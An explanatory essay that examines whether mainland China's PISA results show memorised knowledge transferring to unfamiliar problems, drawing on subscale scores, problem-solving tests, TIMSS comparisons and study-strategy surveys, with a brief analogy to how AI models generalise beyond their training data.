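# What China's PISA results show about memorisation and transfer, and what follows for training and testing AI models

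## What is the argument from China's PISA results, and what would it have to show?

The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, has run it since 2000, usually every three years. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies sat the latest round, in 2025. Students from a few parts of mainland China have taken part since 2009 and have usually scored at or near the top.

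Chinese schools also have a reputation for rote learning, while PISA is meant to test whether students can apply what they know to unfamiliar problems. Some people conclude from this reputation and the results that memorised knowledge does carry over to new problems. They then extend the argument to artificial intelligence (AI), reasoning that if drill works for students in Shanghai, an AI model trained on many test-like problems may also have learned something it can use elsewhere, and its high scores may be a sign of understanding. Whether this argument holds depends on what PISA measures and on several premises that each need their own evidence.

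### What PISA tests

In 2025 most students took a two-hour computer test, then filled in a questionnaire about their background, attitudes and schooling. Every round covers all three subjects and examines one in more depth, which in 2025 was science. Questions typically come in groups based on a real-life situation. Some are multiple-choice and others require a written answer. The test is adaptive, meaning the software chooses later blocks of questions according to how a student did on earlier ones.

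According to the OECD's *What is PISA?*, the test examines how well students can extrapolate from what they have learned and apply it in unfamiliar settings, as well as whether they can reproduce it. Remembered material still counts, because the OECD defines mathematical literacy as the capacity to formulate, employ and interpret mathematics in a variety of contexts, and expressly includes facts and procedures. Students who remember nothing will therefore do badly, but the OECD contends that memory alone is not enough to do well. In *PISA 2025* (2026), Andreas Schleicher, the OECD official who oversees the programme, adds that students do not revise for the test and that it has no effect on their grades.

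PISA reports students' scores and the difficulty of questions on the same point scale. An older mathematics question about the floor of a farmhouse attic has a difficulty of 492 points, and 61% of students across OECD countries answered it correctly. A second question about the same farmhouse has a difficulty of 524 points, and 55% answered it correctly. (The figures for both questions come from an answer key on the website of an Indian school, Kendriya Vidyalaya No. 1 Rewa.) Because every question is placed on this scale, the OECD can compare students who answered different questions.

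PISA scores are usually compared with the OECD average, the mean across the member countries. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* puts it at 482 in science, 463 in mathematics and 461 in reading. In a typical OECD country, about 258 points in science separate a student at the 90th percentile from one at the 10th. The OECD also divides the scale into proficiency levels about 75 points apart. It considers Level 2, which begins at 410 points in science, the baseline every student should reach.

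The OECD estimates that students around the age of 15 gain about 20 points over a year of schooling. In the OECD's foreword to the 2025 results, its secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, equates a 22-point fall in mathematics with just over a year of learning. But 20 is an average. In the latest estimates, which cover ten countries and economies and no part of China, the yearly gain in mathematics ranges from about 7 points in Serbia to about 29 in Scotland. The OECD therefore warns against applying the average mechanically to gaps between countries, so the Chinese students' 115-point lead over the OECD average in science in 2025 can't simply be converted into nearly six years of schooling.

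### Which parts of China took part

China has never entered PISA as a whole country. The mainland participants have changed from round to round:

| Round | Mainland participants with results | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Shanghai | Reading |
| 2012 | Shanghai | Mathematics |
| 2015 | Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu, Guangdong | Science |
| 2018 | Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang | Reading |
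| 2022 | None | Mathematics |
| 2025 | Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang | Science |

The OECD's *China (People's Republic of)* lists the same four places for 2022 as for 2018, but they collected no data in 2022 because their schools were closed at the time of the test, according to the OECD's *PISA 2022 participants*. The *PISA 2025 national report for England* confirms that the same four returned in 2025. The OECD calls them B-S-J-Z (China), after their initials. The switch from Guangdong to Zhejiang matters when comparing 2015 with later rounds because Zhejiang, as Schulte notes, is known for its excellent schools.

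### PISA has no rote test

In a common version of the argument, Chinese students are ahead on tests of both rote knowledge and understanding. Something like it appeared soon after Shanghai's first results, when *why are chinese schoolkids so good* (2010) reported Schleicher as saying that Russia does well in "rote-based assessments" but not in PISA, while China does well in both. Those rote-based assessments were separate from PISA, whose core tests in reading, mathematics and science all aim at application. The PISA tables therefore don't directly show a gap between recall and understanding, and anyone who wants to compare the two has to use material that the OECD produced for other purposes.

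PISA's subscales are one possible way to separate recall from transfer. The 2025 science test sorts questions by three competencies: explaining phenomena, designing and evaluating enquiries (which includes interpreting data), and judging scientific information to make decisions. Older mathematics questions were grouped into clusters by the kind of thinking they required. One cluster, called "reproduction", is the closest PISA comes to a recall category, but it is not very close. The attic question belongs to it, yet students still have to work out an area (144 square metres) rather than recall one. The proficiency levels are no better for this purpose. In science, the lowest levels involve simple, familiar situations and Level 6 involves unfamiliar ones, but Level 6 tasks are also much harder in every other way.

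PISA's additional tests are more informative. In 2025 they included one on computational problem solving, in which students build small programs and models and can consult tutorials, worked examples and feedback as they go. Their scores therefore depend partly on what they learn during the test. Within OECD countries, scores on this test correlate with science scores at 0.76 on average, compared with 0.88 for mathematics and science. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step.) So the additional test overlaps with the core tests but also measures something else. To isolate this, the OECD calculates relative performance, the difference between a score on one test and the score predicted from results on other tests. A group can score high on the additional test and still have a negative relative performance if the score predicted from its science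 results is even higher.

Students also fill in questionnaires about their attitudes and, in some rounds, about how they study. Their answers are evidence about how they learn but don't measure the results.

### Memorisation, understanding and transfer

The argument's terms are easy to misread, so an example will help. Suppose a pupil knows that the area of a circle is πr², where r is the radius, and is then given a problem about a revolving door.

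Memorisation is the storing of facts, procedures or examples so that one can recall them, with or without understanding. Our pupil has memorised the formula. Rote learning is memorisation by repetition, without grasping meaning or reasons. If the pupil repeated the formula until it stuck and has no idea why the radius is squared, that was rote learning. Understanding is a grasp of what a fact or procedure means, why it holds and when it applies. A pupil who understands the formula might explain it by cutting the circle into thin wedges and laying them side by side, points alternately up and down. The wedges form a near-rectangle with height r and width πr, half the circumference, so the area is πr². This pupil may have memorised the formula just as firmly as the first. Much confusion about Chinese classrooms begins with the mistaken assumption that memorisation and understanding exclude each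 other.

Transfer is using something learned in one setting to solve a different problem. For example, a pupil might be told that a revolving door is 3 metres across and has three wings, which divide its circular floor into equal compartments, and be asked for the floor area of each compartment. The pupil finds the area of the circle, about 7.1 square metres, and divides by three. This is near transfer, because the problem closely resembles the exercises in which pupils learn the formula, and a pupil who learned it by rote could well succeed.

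Now suppose that the door has two openings of equal width, opposite each other, and the pupil must work out how wide they can be if air must never blow straight through. The area formula doesn't help. The pupil has to see that air gets through whenever one compartment touches both openings, so each stretch of wall between the openings must be at least as long as the curved edge of a compartment, which is a third of the circumference. The two walls then take up at least two thirds, which leaves each opening at most a sixth, or about 1.6 metres. This is far transfer for a pupil who has only practised areas, but hardly transfer at all for one whose teacher covered a dozen revolving-door problems last term. How far the transfer is depends on what the learner has already met, so nobody can measure it from the problem alone.

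AI researchers use a parallel pair of terms, "training distribution" and "distribution shift". A model learns by adjusting a very large number of internal values until its outputs fit the examples it receives. Its training distribution is the range of those examples and how often each kind appears, such as a great many exercises on the areas of circles and very few on doors. A distribution shift is a difference between the problems a model was trained on and those it now faces. The question about the openings would be a large shift for a model trained on area exercises, but a small one for a model whose training data included many puzzles about moving barriers.

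### The argument step by step

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Students in the tested parts of China learn mainly by rote.
2. PISA's problems are new to them.
3. They score high on those problems.
4. Their way of learning is what causes the high scores.
5. So memorised knowledge transfers to new problems.
6. The training of AI models resembles this kind of learning closely enough for the lesson to carry over.

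If all six hold, a model that has trained on masses of test-like problems should be able to cope with new ones as well.

Schleicher drew the opposite conclusion from the same scores. In the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Top test scores from Shanghai stun educators* in December 2010, he said their real significance is that they "refute the commonly held hypothesis that China just produces rote learning". He assumed that rote learning is not enough to do well on PISA, and inferred that Shanghai's students must be doing something else. The argument above accepts that the students learn by rote, but drops the assumption that rote learning cannot transfer. The scores are equally compatible with both views, so choosing between them requires evidence about how the students learn.

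For premise 1, people often point to the *gaokao*, China's college entrance examination. A Shanghai school principal, Liu Jinghai, described it to KPBS (2010) as a matter of memorisation and rote learning. But what an examination rewards can differ from how students study. Better evidence would come from observed lessons and students' own accounts, set beside the same evidence from other countries, because "mainly by rote" is an implicit comparison. Schleicher, as Tes reported, thinks Britain has more rote learning than China. The evidence would also have to show whether students understand what they memorise.

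To assess premise 2, we need to know what the students had practised. The fact that they did not revise for PISA is weak evidence, since their ordinary lessons and examination papers may be full of similar problems. A comparison of Chinese textbooks with PISA questions would help, as would the students' results on tasks that no school teaches.

The third premise depends on the published scores and on how well the students who took the test represent the places, or the country, that people credit with the result.

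Premise 4 is difficult to establish because rote learning and high scores could occur together without one causing the other. Families, teachers and hours of study might explain the scores instead, and Schleicher said in 2010 that the effects of culture and of the school system were hard to separate. The best evidence would be an experiment that randomly assigned students to different ways of learning. Failing that, researchers can compare students within one school system. If those who rely most on memorising score lower than classmates of similar background, that would be evidence against the premise, however high the system's average score.

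The conclusion in step 5 is limited by how much the test problems differed from what the students had already learned. Success on problems like the one about floor space would show only near transfer, not whether students could answer the question about the openings. Experiments in which people memorise something and then try to solve new problems with it also provide evidence on this step, without relying on Chinese scores.

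Much the same is true of premise 6. Researchers can choose a model's training data, check whether it included the test questions, and change the questions so that a remembered answer is no longer correct. They can rarely do any of this with a school system. Where such experiments exist, they provide direct evidence about AI models, so we need to rely less on the analogy with students.

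## How do Chinese students do on familiar and unfamiliar problems?

According to the OECD, the students who sat PISA in B-S-J-Z in 2025 averaged 612 points in mathematics, 597 in science and 527 in reading, all far above the OECD averages. B-S-J-Z came first in mathematics and science, and second to Singapore in reading. On PISA's additional tests, which are further from schoolwork, Chinese students have scored near or above the average each time, but below what their results in these three core subjects predicted.

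### Core scores since 2009

The table gives the mainland's scores in every round, with the OECD average of the time in brackets.

| Round | Participants | Mathematics | Reading | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Shanghai | 600 (496) | 556 (493) | 575 (501) |
| 2012 | Shanghai | 613 (494) | 570 (496) | 580 (501) |
| 2015 | Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu, Guangdong | 531 (490) | 494 (493) | 518 (493) |
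| 2018 | B-S-J-Z | 591 (489) | 555 (487) | 590 (489) |
| 2025 | B-S-J-Z | 612 (463) | 527 (461) | 597 (482) |

The exception is 2015, when the four places scored 82 points lower in mathematics than Shanghai alone had three years earlier and were only average in reading. China's results therefore depend on which round and which places are considered.

In 2025 B-S-J-Z students led the OECD average by 149 points in mathematics, 115 in science and 66 in reading. The mathematics lead has grown by almost half since 2018, partly because the OECD average fell. *透视PISA中国成绩单* ("A close look at China's PISA results"), a report in the newspaper China Education Daily (欧, 2026), gives the shares of high and low performers. In mathematics, 54% of B-S-J-Z students were high performers, against 8% in OECD countries, and only 4% were low performers, against 35%. In science, 36% were high performers (OECD 7%)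 and 3% were low performers (OECD 26%). B-S-J-Z leads in reading mainly because it has so few weak readers. Only 7% were low performers, against 31% in OECD countries, while 10% were high performers, against 6%.

China's PISA reading score has fallen by 28 points since 2018. Xin Tao of Beijing Normal University, quoted by 欧, is concerned about the decline and suspects that quick, fragmentary reading on screens is crowding out longer texts. But the OECD average fell by 26 points over the same years, so the decline is hardly unique to China.

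Chinese students' lead is largest in mathematics, which is equally consistent with a lot of drill and with very good mathematics teaching. Mathematics depends heavily on what schools teach and how much students practise, whereas people also become good readers by reading outside school.

### Do the parts that need most recall stand out?

If drilling facts and procedures explained the high scores, Chinese students' lead should be largest on questions that depend most on facts and procedures. PISA has no recall scale, but it divides each subject into parts, and some require more remembered knowledge than others.

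The 2012 PISA mathematics test gave separate scores for formulating (turning a situation into a mathematical problem), employing (carrying out the mathematics) and interpreting (working out what the answer means for the original situation). Practice in standard procedures ought to help most with employing, but Shanghai's lead over the OECD average was largest in formulating, at 132 points (624 against 492). It was 120 points in employing (613 against 493) and 82 in interpreting (579 against 497).

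This result counts against the view that the students can only execute what they have learned, because deciding which mathematics a situation calls for is close to what most people mean by application. But students can also practise this skill if their textbooks contain enough word problems of enough kinds. The weaker result in interpreting also leaves some room to suspect that the students are better at doing the mathematics than at understanding what it means.

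The 2012 test also sorted questions by mathematical content, and Shanghai's scores differed more across these categories. It scored 649 in space and shape, which is mostly geometry, about 159 points above the OECD average. In quantity, which covers numbers, measures and estimates, it scored 591, about 96 points above the average. Chinese schools teach a good deal of formal geometry, so this gap may be due more to what the lessons cover than to any general habit of memorising.

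Reading was the main subject in 2018, with separate scales for locating information in a text, understanding it, and evaluating and reflecting on it. B-S-J-Z scored 553, 562 and 565 on these scales, compared with OECD averages of 487, 486 and 489. Students have the text in front of them, so none of these tasks tests recall. Locating information is the most mechanical of the three, and B-S-J-Z students scored slightly lower on it than on the other two.

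For 2025 the OECD reports three science scales:

| Science scale, 2025 | B-S-J-Z | OECD average | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining phenomena | 595 | 482 | 113 |
| Evaluating designs for enquiry | 600 | 481 | 119 |
| Evaluating information for decisions | 596 | 480 | 116 |

Relative to other participants, B-S-J-Z does least well at explaining phenomena, the skill that draws most directly on scientific facts and theories. It does relatively better at judging how someone has investigated a question and whether the data support the conclusion. The OECD warns against making much of such differences, and a spread of five points is tiny beside a lead of more than 110. Judging an experiment also requires what the OECD calls procedural knowledge, such as knowing to identify the variables and repeat measurements to reduce uncertainty, and students can memorise these rules through drilling.

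Other East Asian systems don't share this profile. Chinese Taipei (PISA's name for Taiwan) scored 544 in explaining phenomena but 528 in evaluating information, and Japan's students were also strongest in explaining. Japan has repeatedly done well on PISA's problem-solving tests, even though it would be a better example of rote learning than B-S-J-Z if strength in explaining were a sign of it.

None of the recall-heavy parts stands out, which is modest evidence against the view that Chinese students can only reproduce what they have learned. We can learn little from it about how far their knowledge transfers, because every one of these questions belongs to a school subject.

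### The problem-solving test of 2012

In 2012 about 85,000 students in 44 countries and economies took a computer test of problem solving. The problems had no immediately obvious method of solution. The OECD's *Are 15-year-olds creative problem-solvers?* (2014) gives an unfamiliar vending machine and a malfunctioning electronic device as typical settings. In some tasks students received all the necessary information at the start. In others, which the OECD calls interactive, they had to find some of it by experimenting. No school subject covers these devices, so the test is closer to a test of far transfer than the core tests are.

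Shanghai scored 536 in problem solving, against an OECD average of 500. According to the OECD's *Creative Problem Solving* (2014), 18.3% of Shanghai's students reached the top two levels, compared with 11.4% across OECD countries, and 10.6% were below Level 2, compared with 21.4%. This is a good result, but six systems did as well or better, even though Shanghai had beaten all of them in mathematics, reading and science.

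To judge how surprising that is, the OECD calculated relative performance. It took the students from all participating countries and used a regression, a statistical method for finding the typical relationship between quantities, to estimate which problem-solving score usually goes with a given set of scores in mathematics, reading and science. This produced a predicted score for each student. The OECD then subtracted the predicted score from the actual one and averaged the differences for each country or economy. For Shanghai the average difference was −51, which implies a prediction of about 587:

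536 − 587 = −51

Only Bulgaria, at −54, had a larger shortfall than Shanghai. A score of zero means that students did as well as students around the world with similar core scores. The OECD average was −7, so Shanghai's shortfall was 44 points larger than a typical OECD country's.

Students in Chinese Taipei scored 534 in problem solving, practically the same as Shanghai's students, and the two groups were within a percentage point of each other on every type of task that the OECD reports. But Chinese Taipei scored roughly 50 points lower than Shanghai in each core subject, and its relative performance was only −9. Whatever raised Shanghai's core scores so far above Chinese Taipei's gave its students almost no advantage with unfamiliar devices.

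This could mean that part of Shanghai's core score rests on knowledge that doesn't transfer to unfamiliar problems, or simply that Shanghai's schools are unusually good at teaching mathematics, reading and science. A student who has had excellent algebra lessons will outscore an equally clever student who hasn't, but we wouldn't expect the algebra to help much in working out how to use a vending machine. A group's relative performance can even fall because it gets better at the core subjects. The OECD recognises the same ambiguity in weak systems, where it suggests that a better-than-expected result may show that schools do not make the most of their students' potential in the core subjects.

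#### Paper and computer

Another complication is that in 2012 students took the core tests on paper but the problem-solving test on a computer. That year some places, including Shanghai, also gave students an optional mathematics test on a computer. Shanghai scored 613 on paper and 562 on the computer, a drop of 51 points, whereas Singapore dropped by 7 and Korea by 1. Much of the problem-solving shortfall may therefore have come from working on a screen rather than from unfamiliar problems.

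This comparison is also imperfect, because the computer version differed in its questions as well as its medium. Some questions asked students to use on-screen tools, which made the test less like a textbook exercise. Still, the shortfall appeared in mathematics, which is a school subject, so it only weakly supports the view that Shanghai's students are good at school subjects and poor at everything else.

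#### Learning about a problem and acting on it

Students' pattern of results within the test is also hard to reconcile with the stereotype. The OECD separated tasks where students learn about a situation, by exploring it or representing how it works, from tasks where they use such knowledge to plan and carry out a solution.

| 2012 tasks, percentage solved | Shanghai | OECD average | Difference |
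|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring knowledge | 56.9 | 45.5 | 11.4 |
| Using knowledge | 49.8 | 46.4 | 3.4 |
| All information given | 56.7 | 47.1 | 9.6 |
| Interactive | 50.3 | 43.8 | 6.5 |

Shanghai's students had a large lead in acquiring knowledge and a small one in using it. Someone who had only memorised procedures should show the opposite pattern, struggling to find out how an unfamiliar device works but finding it easier to carry out a plan. The OECD's *PISA 2012 Results* (2014) describes the same relative strength in acquiring knowledge in Hong Kong, Korea, Macao, Singapore and Chinese Taipei, on tasks that require students to understand, formulate or represent new knowledge. In mathematics, Shanghai's students were also strongest at formulating.

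The results on interactive tasks fit the stereotype somewhat better. Shanghai's lead was smaller on these than on tasks that gave all the information at the start, which might reflect less experience with open-ended exploration. Its students still solved more of the interactive tasks than the OECD average.

#### Vocational students

A comparison within Shanghai avoids the difficulty of comparing whole countries. More than one in eight students there attended a vocational programme. According to the OECD, these students did significantly better in problem solving than students in general programmes with similar scores in mathematics, reading and science.

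The OECD suggests that vocational courses may prepare students better for practical problems they do not usually meet at school, or that vocational students may have problem-solving ability that their academic lessons fail to develop. Under either explanation, two students in the same city with the same core scores can differ in how they cope with an unfamiliar problem, and the kind of schooling they have had seems to matter. But students do not enter vocational programmes at random, which makes the evidence for an effect of schooling much weaker.

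### The collaborative test of 2015

In 2015 the additional test covered solving problems with other people. Each student chatted with computer-simulated partners by choosing from prepared replies, and had to share information, agree on a plan and keep the group on task. Using simulated partners made it possible to give every student comparable ones.

Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Guangdong averaged 496, just below the OECD average of 500. This was again lower than expected from their core results, which included 531 in mathematics and 518 in science. Singapore scored 561, Japan 552 and Hong Kong 541.

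Of the three additional tests, this one is the least relevant to memorisation. A student can lose points for poor teamwork, which has nothing to do with whether knowledge transfers. The test also required a lot of reading, and the four places were only average in reading that year. Their result also doesn't represent B-S-J-Z, because they included Guangdong instead of Zhejiang.

### The computational test of 2025

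The latest additional test covered computational problem solving. According to the OECD, it consisted of two long units whose programming and modelling tasks became steadily harder. Students at Level 1 make minor changes to a simple program. Students at Level 3 combine commands into working programs and run basic controlled experiments to find out how one factor affects another. Students at Level 6 write programs without errors or unnecessary steps.

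B-S-J-Z scored 560, behind Macao (572) and Singapore (563), though the difference from Singapore is not statistically significant. The OECD average was 500. The opening summary of the OECD's chapter mistakenly lists B-S-J-Z at 572 because it matches the top three scores to the wrong places. The correct scores are in the chapter's table, the OECD's executive summary, and *Mean scores of participating education systems in PISA 2025*, a list published by Singapore's Ministry of Education.

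The prediction works a little differently from the one in 2012. Instead of combining the three core subjects, the OECD makes a separate prediction from each, and its main comparison uses science. It pools students from all participating countries and fits a curve of the form

predicted score = a + bs + cs² + ds³

where s is a student's science score and the computer chooses a, b, c and d so that the curve runs as close as possible to the students' actual results. The squared and cubed terms allow the curve to bend, in case an extra ten points in science go with a bigger gain among weak students than among strong ones.

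Science and computational problem solving scores are not perfectly correlated, so the curve already predicts that outstanding science students will be a little less outstanding at programming. B-S-J-Z scored below even this lower prediction. Among participants that scored above the OECD average in computational problem solving, only Finland also fell below its predicted score. The four largest shortfalls were 87 points in Kenya, 55 in Uzbekistan, 43 in Azerbaijan and 42 in Armenia, so B-S-J-Z's was at most about 42 points.

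B-S-J-Z scored 37 points above Singapore in science and 49 above it in mathematics, but 3 points below it in computational problem solving. As in the 2012 comparison with Chinese Taipei, mainland students had a clear lead in the core subjects and lost it when the tasks changed.

The difference between paper and screen cannot explain the shortfall this time, since B-S-J-Z took all the tests on computers, but programming lessons might. Students who have already written loops and conditions in class will find such a test much more familiar than those who haven't, so places that teach more programming may score above their predictions without their students being any better at unfamiliar problems. The shortfall also depends on using science scores for the prediction. B-S-J-Z led the OECD average by 60 points in computational problem solving, which is far less than its lead in mathematics or science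 but about the same as its lead in reading, so a comparison with reading would show little shortfall.

Whatever the cause, 560 is a high score on a test that rewards learning on the spot, and students who had only memorised answers could not have reached it.

### The rest of East Asia

The additional tests do not support the broad claim that hard-working students across the wider region get through their exams by memorising. People who cite the Chinese results often have this picture of the region in mind.

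| System | 2012 score | 2012 relative performance | 2025 score | 2025 relative performance, given science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 562 | +2 | 563 | Not negative |
| Korea | 561 | +14 | 538 | Not negative |
| Japan | 552 | +11 | 557 | Not negative |
| Macao | 540 | +8 | 572 | More than +30 |
| Hong Kong | 540 | −16 | 545 | More than +30 |
| Mainland participants | 536 | −51 | 560 | Negative |
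| Chinese Taipei | 534 | −9 | 551 | Not negative |

In 2012, students in Korea, Japan and Macao did significantly better than students elsewhere with similar core scores, and students in Singapore did about as well as predicted. In 2025, Hong Kong and Macao were among the six participants with the largest advantages. Korea and Japan are also known for taking examinations seriously, so if exam drill left students unable to solve unfamiliar problems, students there should have struggled too.

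The scores rule out a single East Asian pattern of high marks in school subjects and poor results elsewhere. The shortfall is mainly among the mainland Chinese participants, so an explanation has to identify a relevant difference between Shanghai and South Korea. Korean and Japanese students may not really learn by rote, or they may do so without harm, but we can't tell which from the scores.

Hong Kong's results are also a reason not to treat relative performance as a fixed trait. The city scored 16 points below prediction in 2012 and more than 30 above in 2025, on a different test and with a different method of prediction. Its actual scores were similar, at 540 and 545, each on a scale with an OECD average of 500, but the baseline changed a great deal. The University of Hong Kong, which ran the 2025 test there, reports that the city's core scores had dropped by 18 to 24 points since 2022,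 leaving science at 496 (HKU, 2026). A lower science score lowers the prediction, making it easier to exceed.

HKU nonetheless reasonably regards the computational result as a real strength, since 42.9% of students reached the top two levels, compared with 26% across OECD countries. But it also concludes from the falling core scores that students need more practice with unfamiliar and complex problems. The same 15-year-olds can appear good or bad at handling novelty, depending on the test.

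### Physics knowledge and scientific reasoning

Some researchers outside PISA have given Chinese and American students separate tests of knowledge and reasoning. The best-known comparison, *Learning and Scientific Reasoning* (Bao et al., 2009), tested first-year science and engineering students in both countries who had not yet taken university physics. The Chinese students had studied physics every term from grade 8 to grade 12, while only about a third of American high-school students took a two-semester physics course.

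The Chinese students averaged 86% on a test of mechanics, and the Americans averaged 49%. The averages on electricity and magnetism were 66% and 27%. Bao and colleagues also gave a reasoning test, though not to the same set of students. It covers topics such as proportions, probability and controlling variables in an experiment, and needs hardly any physics. The Chinese students averaged 75% on it and the Americans 74%.

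Bao and colleagues concluded that years of rigorous teaching in scientific content do little for general scientific reasoning. The result resembles Shanghai's in 2012. In both cases, students had a very large advantage in the subject and little or none beyond it. This is a serious problem for the wider argument, because if knowledge of physics spread readily to other kinds of thinking, five years of studying it should have raised scores on the reasoning test at least slightly.

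The Chinese students' knowledge of physics, however, was more than rote. They averaged 86% on the Force Concept Inventory, a mechanics test. Its questions are about moving objects, use everyday language and require no calculations. Physics teachers value it because students who can solve textbook equations often fail it. The high average suggests that most of these students understood the concepts, so the study separates knowledge of a subject from general reasoning rather than memorisation from understanding.

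The students in the study had all chosen science or engineering, so they did not represent young people in either country. The reasoning test was fairly easy for them, so it was less able to detect differences among the best. Equal scores are also not evidence that Chinese students are weak at reasoning.

### Routine and open problems in mathematics

Jinfa Cai, who studies mathematics education, made a similar comparison among younger pupils in *Mathematical Thinking Involved in U.S. and Chinese Students' Solving of Process-Constrained and Process-Open Problems* (2000). He gave twelve problems to sixth-graders in Guiyang, in south-western China, and Milwaukee, in the United States. Six were process-constrained, which means that a pupil can solve them using a standard procedure. The other six were process-open, which means that they have no obvious procedure and can be solved in several ways.

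The Chinese pupils did better on the first six problems and the American pupils on the other six. Cai also found that the pupils in Guiyang preferred routine algorithms and symbols, while those in Milwaukee more often used drawings and other concrete representations.

A problem from Cai's comparisons illustrates the difference. Seven girls share two pizzas equally and three boys share one, and the pupil must say whether each girl gets as much as each boy. One way is to compare the fractions 2/7 and 1/3, which works for any numbers. Another is to picture three girls at each pizza, like the boys, and notice that one girl is left over, so the girls must get less. This second method requires no fractions, but the pupil has to look at the problem before choosing a technique.

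Cai's results are the most direct support for the claim that Chinese pupils are better at routine problems than at open ones, but they are narrow. The pupils came from Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou, which was one of China's poorest provinces, and they may have had little in common with pupils in Shanghai. The study is more than 25 years old, and China has since revised its mathematics curriculum. A pupil who turns every problem into symbols may also be applying knowledge flexibly, in a form that a test of open problems does not always reward.

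### PISA and TIMSS

If Chinese students were strong in recall and weak in application, they should do better on a test that follows the school curriculum than on PISA. The Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study (TIMSS) is such a test. It tests pupils in grades 4 and 8 on material commonly taught in the countries that take it, and reports separate results for knowing, applying and reasoning. The results for knowing are close to the recall scale that PISA lacks. However, no part of mainland China participates in TIMSS.

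Results from other countries show that TIMSS and PISA can produce quite different rankings. In the 2015 TIMSS, Russian eighth-graders scored 538 in mathematics and those in New Zealand scored 493. In PISA the same year, Russia scored 494 and New Zealand 495. Russia's 45-point lead on curriculum mathematics disappeared on PISA's applied questions, which is consistent with Schleicher's remark about Russia and rote-based assessments.

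Singapore, Korea, Chinese Taipei, Hong Kong and Japan took the first five places in TIMSS and were all well above the average in PISA, so their performance doesn't collapse from one test to the other. Singapore's eighth-graders were strongest on knowing, whereas Japan's did better on applying and reasoning, so the five are not all strongest at recall.

The gap between the tests may also reflect their content and sampling rather than a difference between memory and understanding. In *Comparing the Similarities and Differences of PISA 2003 and TIMSS*, Margaret Wu (2010) found that Western countries tended to do relatively better in PISA, and Asian and eastern European countries in TIMSS. She attributed the differences to two causes. The tests give different weights to topics such as algebra and data, which suits some curricula better than others. TIMSS also selects pupils by grade while PISA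 selects them by age, so pupils in countries where children start school late have had fewer years of lessons when they take PISA.

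## Do Chinese students learn by rote?

Some Chinese students learn by rote, especially when an exam is near. The argument's first premise requires that students in the tested parts of China learn mainly by rote, but the evidence does not show this. In a large 2012 survey, students in Shanghai described their study habits in mathematics much as students elsewhere did. Interviews suggest that many Chinese learners repeat material to understand it, although these studies are small and most took place outside the mainland.

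### The 2012 questionnaire

Mathematics was the main subject in PISA 2012, and the student questionnaire included four questions about how students study it. Each question offered three statements, and students had to pick the one that described them best. Echazarra, Salinas and colleagues (2016), in *How teachers teach and students learn*, a working paper for the OECD, give the full wording. In shortened form, the choices were:

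| | Memorisation | Elaboration | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Learn as much as I can by heart for a test | Relate new concepts to what I know | Work out the most important parts |
| b | Check whether I remember earlier work | Think of new ways to get the answer | Find out what I haven't understood |
| c | Go over problems until I could solve them asleep | Relate the work to other subjects | Work out exactly what I need to learn |
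| d | Go through examples again and again | Think about uses in everyday life | Look for more information when stuck |

Students did not see the column headings. Elaboration means connecting new material with other knowledge, and control means planning and checking one's own study. The memorisation index counts how many times a student chose a statement from the first column, so it runs from 0 to 4. The OECD average was 1.25, compared with about 0.8 for elaboration and nearly 2 for control.

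Only the first memorisation statement describes rote learning. Echazarra and colleagues regard the other three as closer to drill and practice, which a student can do with full understanding. The answers to question a are therefore more relevant here than the index as a whole:

| | Students who learn by heart for a mathematics test |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 37% |
| Australia | 35% |
| United States | 29% |
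| Canada | 26% |
| **Shanghai** | **25%** |
| Singapore | 22% |
| OECD average | 21% |
| Korea | 17% |
| Chinese Taipei | 16% |
| Macao | 15% |
| Japan | 12% |
| Hong Kong | 10% |

People often use these figures to answer the stereotype by arguing that East Asian students memorise less than others. Education Week (2016) reported that many of the countries with the best mathematics results are not those where memorisation is most dominant. The OECD's *Is memorisation a good strategy for learning mathematics?* (2016) lists Shanghai among the places where fewer students report memorising than in some English-speaking countries. Echazarra and colleagues make the same comparison in their working paper but leave Shanghai out.

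The reply fits Japan and Hong Kong well but Shanghai only in part. Shanghai's memorisation index was just below the OECD average, and lower than those of the United Kingdom, Ireland, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. But the share of its students who learn by heart was four percentage points above the OECD average and more than double Hong Kong's. *Learning Strategies as Moderators Between Motivation and Mathematics Performance* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) found a similar exception in the 2012 answers from Shanghai, Singapore, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao. It used latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. Most students in the five places relied on control strategies, and few outside Shanghai reported memorisation.

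Within the region, a higher share of students learning by heart didn't consistently go with a weaker result on the 2012 problem-solving test. Shanghai had the highest share and fell furthest below its predicted score, but Hong Kong had the lowest share and also scored below its prediction. Korea had a higher share than Japan or Macao, yet performed best relative to its prediction.

### Memorisers and hard questions

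If memorised material carried over easily to new problems, students who rely on memorising should keep up with their classmates on hard questions as well as easy ones. Echazarra and colleagues tested this on 84 mathematics questions, using data from the 48 countries and economies that had not chosen an easier set of questions.

They measured the difference as a ratio of odds. The odds of solving a question are the probability of solving it divided by the probability of failing, so a 75% chance of success means odds of 3. An odds ratio of 1 means that memorising made no difference, and a ratio below 1 means that students who memorised more did worse.

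On an easy question about a bar chart, which 87% of students answered correctly, the average odds ratio across OECD countries was exactly 1. The hardest question in the test was about a revolving door and required much the same kind of reasoning as the earlier problem about its openings. Only 3% of students solved it. According to the OECD, each extra point on the memorisation index went with almost 31% lower odds of success, a ratio of about 0.69. Between students at the bottom of the index and those at the top, there are four such steps:

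0.69 × 0.69 × 0.69 × 0.69 ≈ 0.23

The odds of solving the problem were therefore less than a quarter as high for the heaviest memorisers as for students who never chose a memorisation statement. If 3% of students with an index of 0 solved the problem, we would expect about 2.1% of those with an index of 1 and 0.7% of those with an index of 4 to solve it.

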